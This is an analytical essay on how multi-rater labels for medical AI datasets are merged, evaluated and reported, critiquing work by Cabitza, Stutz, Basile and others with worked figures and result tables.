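A developer needs to know how accurate the labels are to use any of these formulas. Cabitza and colleagues estimate this with the degree of fineness, which is the share of gold-standard labels that should be correct given each rater's error rate and the reduction. When the reduction is a majority vote, the degree of fineness is one minus the probability that more than half of the raters are wrong. The 96.6% figure for three radiologists is a degree of fineness. The calculation assumes that each rater is equally likely to err on every case and that raters err independently.

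Neither assumption held for the thirteen radiologists who relabelled the knee scans. Their majority vote matched MRNet 86% of the time, but the formula predicts 90.5% for just three of them. Cabitza and colleagues therefore recommend treating fineness as an upper limit.

They also call it a good proxy for label accuracy, because the two had a correlation above 0.80. That correlation is weak support, since they calculated it from only six points for each reduction, the averages for panels of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 raters. Both quantities rise as panels grow, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed, even if their values were far apart.

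The number of raters they ask for varies within the same paper. They call for at least seven in one passage, mention at least nine in the conclusion, and calculate that ten are needed if each is 81% accurate. The seven and the ten are both meant to produce labels that are 95% right. By the fineness formula, however, five raters with 81% accuracy would almost reach that goal (94.9%) and seven would exceed it (97.2%), as would three raters with 89% accuracy.

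The figure of ten comes from a theorem about how many raters are *sufficient*, and such theorems usually give a number above the minimum needed. The authors nevertheless call the figure optimistic, because it assumes independent errors. They are right that shared mistakes are the larger problem. On the knee scans, adding more raters who had the same training and saw the same low-resolution images would probably not have helped much.

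Other researchers ask for far fewer raters. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) suggests using at least two pathologists or a virtual panel. In the study, a panel of pathologists reviewed 792 cases. All of them agreed on 53.5% of the cases, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on only 10 of 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive. The panel also disagreed with the local pathologist's diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. Two pathologists can reveal that a case is disputed, but if they disagree, a developer still needs another way to settle the label.

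### Scoring a model without a settled diagnosis

Another approach is to test a model without treating one merged label as the truth. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) tried this at Google with a collection of skin photographs in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, a version of which appeared in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025. They cite *The Elephant in the Machine* among earlier work on the problem.

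Each case had three photographs, and several dermatologists had chosen the conditions they considered possible from 419 options and ranked them by likelihood. Earlier developers had merged these rankings by giving a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on. They treated the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the merged ranking for each case. The versions vary more if the dermatologists disagree or if the person running the test trusts them less. A model's adjusted accuracy is how often its three suggestions include the top condition, averaged over all versions and cases.

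In one case, six dermatologists were divided over a spot that was most likely either a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, and either could rank first depending on the version. A diagnostic model that suggested hemangioma but not melanoma included the top condition in 70% of the versions under one statistical model and 52% under the other. A diagnostic model that suggested both included it in 100% and 99%.

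In at least a quarter of all cases, the top condition was clearly uncertain. The four models generally had lower adjusted accuracy than accuracy on the merged labels, and the drop was larger when the dermatologists were trusted less. At a medium level of trust, accuracy varied by up to 4 points between the best and worst of the 1,000 versions. That spread measures uncertainty in the score, not how much ordinary testing overstates accuracy. The models did much worse when they had to name the same top two or three conditions as the dermatologists, and this stricter test also changed which model scored highest.

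The study supports Cabitza's view that a single figure based on merged labels hides much uncertainty. It gives less support to his claim that the figure is too high by a calculable amount, because Stutz and colleagues had no independent record of the correct diagnoses and so could not measure actual accuracy. Some of the drop comes from the method. Even a model that always named only the panel's most likely condition would score lower, since that condition does not come first in every version. No one knows the right level of trust, so they report results for a range of levels.

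Two dermatologists also reviewed some of the most disputed cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes by the raters. This agrees with Cabitza's belief that most variation is natural, although the exercise was informal and involved only two people.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes a simpler option, which is to use existing versions of AUC and similar measures that accept a probability, such as the share of raters who chose "melanoma", in place of a yes-or-no label. They take hardly any more computing time than the ordinary versions.

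Neither method can detect a mistake that the whole panel shares. The statistical models in the Google study assume that dermatologists judge each case independently, so they treat a unanimous diagnosis as nearly certain even if it is wrong. If MRNet was right about the 25 knee images on which an overwhelming majority of the radiologists disagreed with it, adjusted scoring would still have given a higher score to a model that matched the radiologists.

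## Keeping the disagreement instead of voting it away

The Google researchers kept the dermatologists' separate opinions when they tested their models. Cabitza would keep such opinions for training too. He developed this position, which he calls perspectivism, with Andrea Campagner and the computational linguist Valerio Basile. Basile and colleagues first set it out in a 2021 preprint, and a revised version appeared in 2023 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

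### A weak form and a strong form

Developers who merge labels by majority vote treat the minority's labels as mistakes. According to Basile and colleagues, this practice rests on two false assumptions: that every case has exactly one correct interpretation, and that disagreement is always bad. Raters do make mistakes, but they also disagree because a case fits several labels at once, because the condition changes over time, or because the available labels don't fit the case.

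In the weak form of perspectivism, developers collect labels from many raters and then merge them into one per case. A meeting where everyone can speak also counts. In the strong form, developers keep all the labels through both training and testing. The easiest way to do this is to copy each case into the training data once for every label it received.

Few people would object to the weak form, which the more careful developers already follow. The strong form is the new part of the proposal, and it needs evidence that the extra labels improve models.

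### One scan, eight votes to five

Suppose thirteen radiologists look at a knee scan, and eight call it abnormal and five normal. Campagner, Ciucci and colleagues (2021), in *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory*, a paper that Cabitza co-wrote, describe several reductions that a developer could apply:

| Reduction | What the model receives | How often training uses "abnormal" |
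|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "abnormal" | 100% |
| Probability label | "abnormal" 0.62, "normal" 0.38 | 62% |
| Fuzzy label | "abnormal" 1, "normal" 0.63 | 69% |
| Set of admissible labels | "abnormal" or "normal" | 50% |

After a majority vote, this scan looks the same as one that all thirteen radiologists called abnormal. The probability label preserves the size of the split and loses only who voted which way. The fuzzy label divides each option's votes by the winner's votes, so it shows how plausible the losing option is compared with the winner. The set contains a single label only if that label has at least 73% of the votes, the threshold in the paper's experiments. With thirteen raters, that means at least ten votes, so splits of 7–6, 8–5 and 9–4 all become "abnormal or normal".

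Ordinary training algorithms need one label per case, so Campagner and colleagues train many models. For each model, a program draws one label per case at random, with the frequencies in the last column. (For the fuzzy label, the program gives the winner its lead of 0.375 and divides the remaining 0.625 equally between both labels.) Some models are therefore trained with the disputed scan labelled "abnormal" and others with it labelled "normal". The finished models vote on new cases, but the published method reports only the winning answer, so a user would not see the split unless developers chose to show it.

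### What the models gained

The team tested the idea on six datasets, and Campagner reprints the full results in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*. Only one dataset had labels from several real people, 11 raters who had looked for tumour cells circulating in the blood in 617 microscope images. Two others were public medical datasets with one label per patient, for which the team simulated 11 raters with simple computer models. The last three were artificial, with 21 simulated raters. Some guessed, and the rest were right about 95% of the time.

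| Dataset | Raters used | Majority vote | Set of labels | Fuzzy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 9 | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| Artificial, 10% guessing | 19 | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Artificial, 25% guessing | 19 | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| Artificial, 50% guessing | 19 | 61% | 65% | 71% |

On the tumour cells, keeping the disagreement gained four points over majority vote with nine raters. With three raters, the set gained two points and the fuzzy label gained none. Adding raters helped more, since majority vote alone rose six points, from 80% with one rater to 86% with three.

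The team scored the tumour-cell models only on images that all 11 raters had labelled the same way. Those labels are fairly safe to treat as correct, but this choice leaves out the disputed images, which are the focus of the proposal. The comparison was also uneven, because majority vote used a single random forest (itself a collection of decision trees), while the other methods used a committee of random forests. The team itself credits the gains to combining many models. With a single rater, all the methods scored 80%, which suggests that a committee adds little if its members learn from identical labels. A committee trained on varied but uninformative labels would have been a useful comparison.

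The paper also includes a fourth method. Its printed formula gives the two labels nearly even odds in disputed cases, so it should behave almost exactly like the set. But the two methods differ by two points on the diabetes data with nine raters, so gains of that size may be noise. The team did not test the plain probability label.

The results on the artificial datasets are harder to accept. If half of 19 raters guess and the others are right 95% of the time, their majority vote is right in about 99% of cases. A model trained on those votes should do about as well as one trained where only 10% of raters guess, but it scored 61% while the other scored 88%. Something other than the labels must have differed between the two datasets. The paper also reports an alpha of −0.35 for all 21 raters in the worst dataset, which is impossible because alpha cannot fall below −0.05 with 21 raters. The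 evidence for a benefit in medicine therefore consists of one set of cell images and two sets of simulated raters.

Basile and colleagues acknowledge three drawbacks. Developers need more raters, which is expensive when the raters are doctors, and the paper suggests at least 12 for a yes-or-no label. Most standard training methods cannot use several labels per case without changes. Testing is also harder, because there is no longer a single reference to compare the model with. In the tumour-cell experiment, for example, the team could only get an answer key by setting the disputed images aside. More elaborate ways of merging labels do not always help, either. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how developers label text datasets, mentions one team that tried a probabilistic method and got better results from majority vote.

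### Asking the experts to look again

Other researchers try to resolve disagreement. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) argues for this approach in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease behind one of the celebrated results that Cabitza questioned in 2017. One early sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny, easily missed bulge in a blood vessel of the retina. If two of three specialists overlook it, a majority vote records a healthy eye, and a probability label records a one-in-three chance of disease. If the three discuss the photograph, the one who noticed the bulge can point it out to the others. On this view, the dissenter has information that the others lack, and a model should not learn from the others' oversight.

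In the study, three retina specialists discussed their differences until they agreed on a grade. The paper describes the result as a more rigorous reference than a majority vote, especially for missed microaneurysms and for image flaws that resemble disease. It acknowledges that three specialists is a small number. It also recommends using a better test where one exists, which for swelling at the centre of the retina would be optical coherence tomography, a cross-sectional scan.

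*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of a national screening programme, describes such a procedure. Two specialists graded each image independently. If they still disagreed after grading it three times each, a senior specialist decided. But the specialists reviewed only some of the images. When the algorithm and the local grader agreed on one of the others, their grade became the reference, so any mistake they shared counted as correct.

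The outcome can also depend on who settles the dispute. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, sent disputed labels either to medical experts or to fact checkers. The original annotators' precision (the share of the errors they marked that the final labels confirmed) varied notably depending on which group settled the disputes. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which experts disagreed on more than half of their judgments about Parkinson's disease, and still disagreed on some even after discussing them as a group. They also worry that some raters are too intimidated to defend a minority view in a meeting.

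Discussion seems the better choice for a finding that a second look can confirm, because it corrects the label, while keeping the original votes only marks it as doubtful. The case for perspectivism is stronger when experts still disagree after looking carefully and hearing each other out.

### Telling an error from a difference of opinion

Cabitza's clearest example of such a task comes from outside medicine. In *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition* (2022), Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli showed 198 students 30 photographs of faces, all taken from a video of an online class. The students rated how strongly each face expressed seven emotions, such as enjoyment, anger and fear. About half had first watched the silent 28-second video.

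Alpha ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, depending on the emotion and on how the authors compared the answers. Basile and colleagues summarize this as an average of 0.44 and say that raters agreed with the majority less than half the time. But the emotion study does not report that rate, and alpha does not measure it. With two equally common labels, an alpha of 0.44 means that two raters agree 72% of the time.

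The video raised agreement significantly on six of the nine measures, for example from 0.50 to 0.58 for sadness, so some of the disagreement came from missing information. Another 51 students rated a set in which five photographs appeared twice. When they judged which emotions were strongest, their agreement with themselves was 0.41, not much above the 0.34 between different students who had seen the video. The gap was wider when they rated the strength of a single emotion. For enjoyment, agreement was 0.62 within students and 0.42 between them. The students therefore had some stable views of their own but were also quite inconsistent. The paper concludes that no one can speak of accuracy in facial emotion recognition, because there is no reliable reference for counting errors.

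ϱ, the reliability score that Cabitza and his colleagues built for the knee scans, rests on a very different assumption, that each case has one correct label. The score falls whenever raters disagree. In an 8–5 split, only 38 of the 78 possible pairs of raters agree, so the case cannot score above 0.49, whether the five dissenters are careless or have a good point. The 2023 paper recommends that developers report ϱ or a similar measure, but it also recommends using raters with different origins, cultures and skills, who will probably lower the score.

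For a torn ligament, a developer can keep all thirteen labels for training and still hold that some of them are wrong. A surgeon can look inside the knee and check, so the 8–5 split expresses uncertainty about a fact. A probability label of 0.62 then works as a forecast, and it is a good one if surgeons find tears in about 62% of such knees. No comparable check can settle which emotion a face in a photograph shows. The split itself may be the best available description there, so the developer would have to test the label against the spread of opinions instead.

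Basile and colleagues come close to this distinction in the preprint when they place tasks on an "intersubjectivity spectrum" from subjective to objective. A task's position should help developers choose between the weak and the strong form. But they base the position on how much raters agree, and low agreement has more than one cause, so a blurred scan of a torn ligament and an ambiguous face could get similar positions. For diagnoses with low agreement, they suggest weighting the raters to find the most reliable labels, which again assumes that some labels are better than others.

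The 2023 version lists separating error from legitimate difference among its open problems, and adds that researchers still need to establish when this is possible at all. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how hard it is even for a routine image. A panel of radiologists regraded 50 knee X-rays from a public collection on a standard arthritis scale, where grade 0 is healthy, grade 1 is doubtful and grade 2 or above means disease. Of the 25 knees originally graded 0, the panel moved 14 to grade 1 and five to grade 2 or above. It also moved nine of the 25 knees originally graded as diseased down to grade 1. The original labels may have been wrong, but the new panel also gave higher grades on average, and the study could not rule out that the two groups used different thresholds for the same grades.

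### What developers should publish

Much of what Cabitza asks of developers does not depend on an answer to that problem. Basile and colleagues want them to report:

- how many raters they used, with their professions and years of experience
- what they paid or offered the raters, and what instructions they gave
- how long the labelling took and, in medicine, under what conditions
- a chance-adjusted measure of the raters' agreement
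- how they merged the labels

They also suggest letting raters choose several labels or "none of these", and recording each rater's confidence. They and the signatories of a manifesto on the subject call for developers to release the unmerged labels. *On the Gold Standard*, a set of University of Milano-Bicocca slides for a doctoral course in 2021/22, suggests that developers who won't do this publish measures of the labels' quality, or at the very least a kappa or alpha.

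Many developers do not meet these modest requests. The review of text datasets, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, found that 46% of labelling projects reported unclearly, or not at all, how they had merged their labels. Unmerged labels are the most useful item on the list, because other researchers can merge them differently or check whether the same few raters keep dissenting. The Google team needed them to re-score its skin models.

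### The 2026 editorial

In a June 2026 editorial for the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, Cabitza, Giuseppe Jurman, Filippo Molinari and Riccardo Bellazzi call unreliable ground truth the "first and perhaps most fundamental flaw" in medical machine learning. They ask developers to have several experts label the data and merge their labels in a suitable way, to use post-mortem diagnoses where available, and to model uncertainty explicitly instead of hiding it behind a single category. They also point out that developers are inconsistent in wanting training data from real hospitals, with all the mess of everyday care, while assuming that the labels are clean.

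The editorial is an argument and contains no new data. It also does not resolve the tension in Cabitza's work. A post-mortem diagnosis is useful as a reference only if there is a right answer to find, but the authors also write that doctors can legitimately give the same clinical state different codes.

Besides unreliable labels, the editorial's list of flaws includes poorly chosen decision thresholds, scores without margins of error, and too little testing in other hospitals. The editorial recommends that journals require, at a minimum, external validation, checks across different patient groups and settings, and open reporting of calibration (whether predicted risks match what happens) and uncertainty. Labels from several experts are not among these requirements, which is odd because they are the remedy for the most fundamental flaw. A journal that adopted the requirements could still publish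 a model whose developers relied on one doctor's labels.

### Is every ground truth a construction?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further than Cabitza in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They cite the 2023 perspectivist paper with approval, but they think the problem starts well before anyone merges labels. People decide what to observe, which instruments to use, which categories to offer and who may assign them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth, and this is true even when a panel agrees unanimously.

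Högberg and colleagues give the example of a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers grouped the same terrain into five broader types, a new model reached 92%. The better set of labels depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions. Högberg and colleagues therefore use the term "situated reliability", meaning that a ground truth is reliable only for a particular context. They ask developers to build several ground truths for the same problem and report how a model does on each.

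They answer four objections. Some people see datasets as simply the best available record of natural facts. They reply that every step of making a dataset involves choices, and that ignoring those choices makes better ones harder to find. They dispute the idea that an expert is an oracle or a neutral sensor, citing evidence that medical experts disagree with each other and with themselves. They say that more data or more kinds of data might improve a model but would not remove the choices behind its labels. They accept that documenting all this takes work, but consider it necessary for people to use the models appropriately.

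The reply to the first objection doesn't fully support the claim in their title that no ground truth is an objective truth. It shows that other labels were possible, but not that all of them would be equally good. Someone has to decide what counts as a torn ligament and which patients to operate on, but a surgeon's direct view of the knee is still a better check on a scan than another vote among radiologists.
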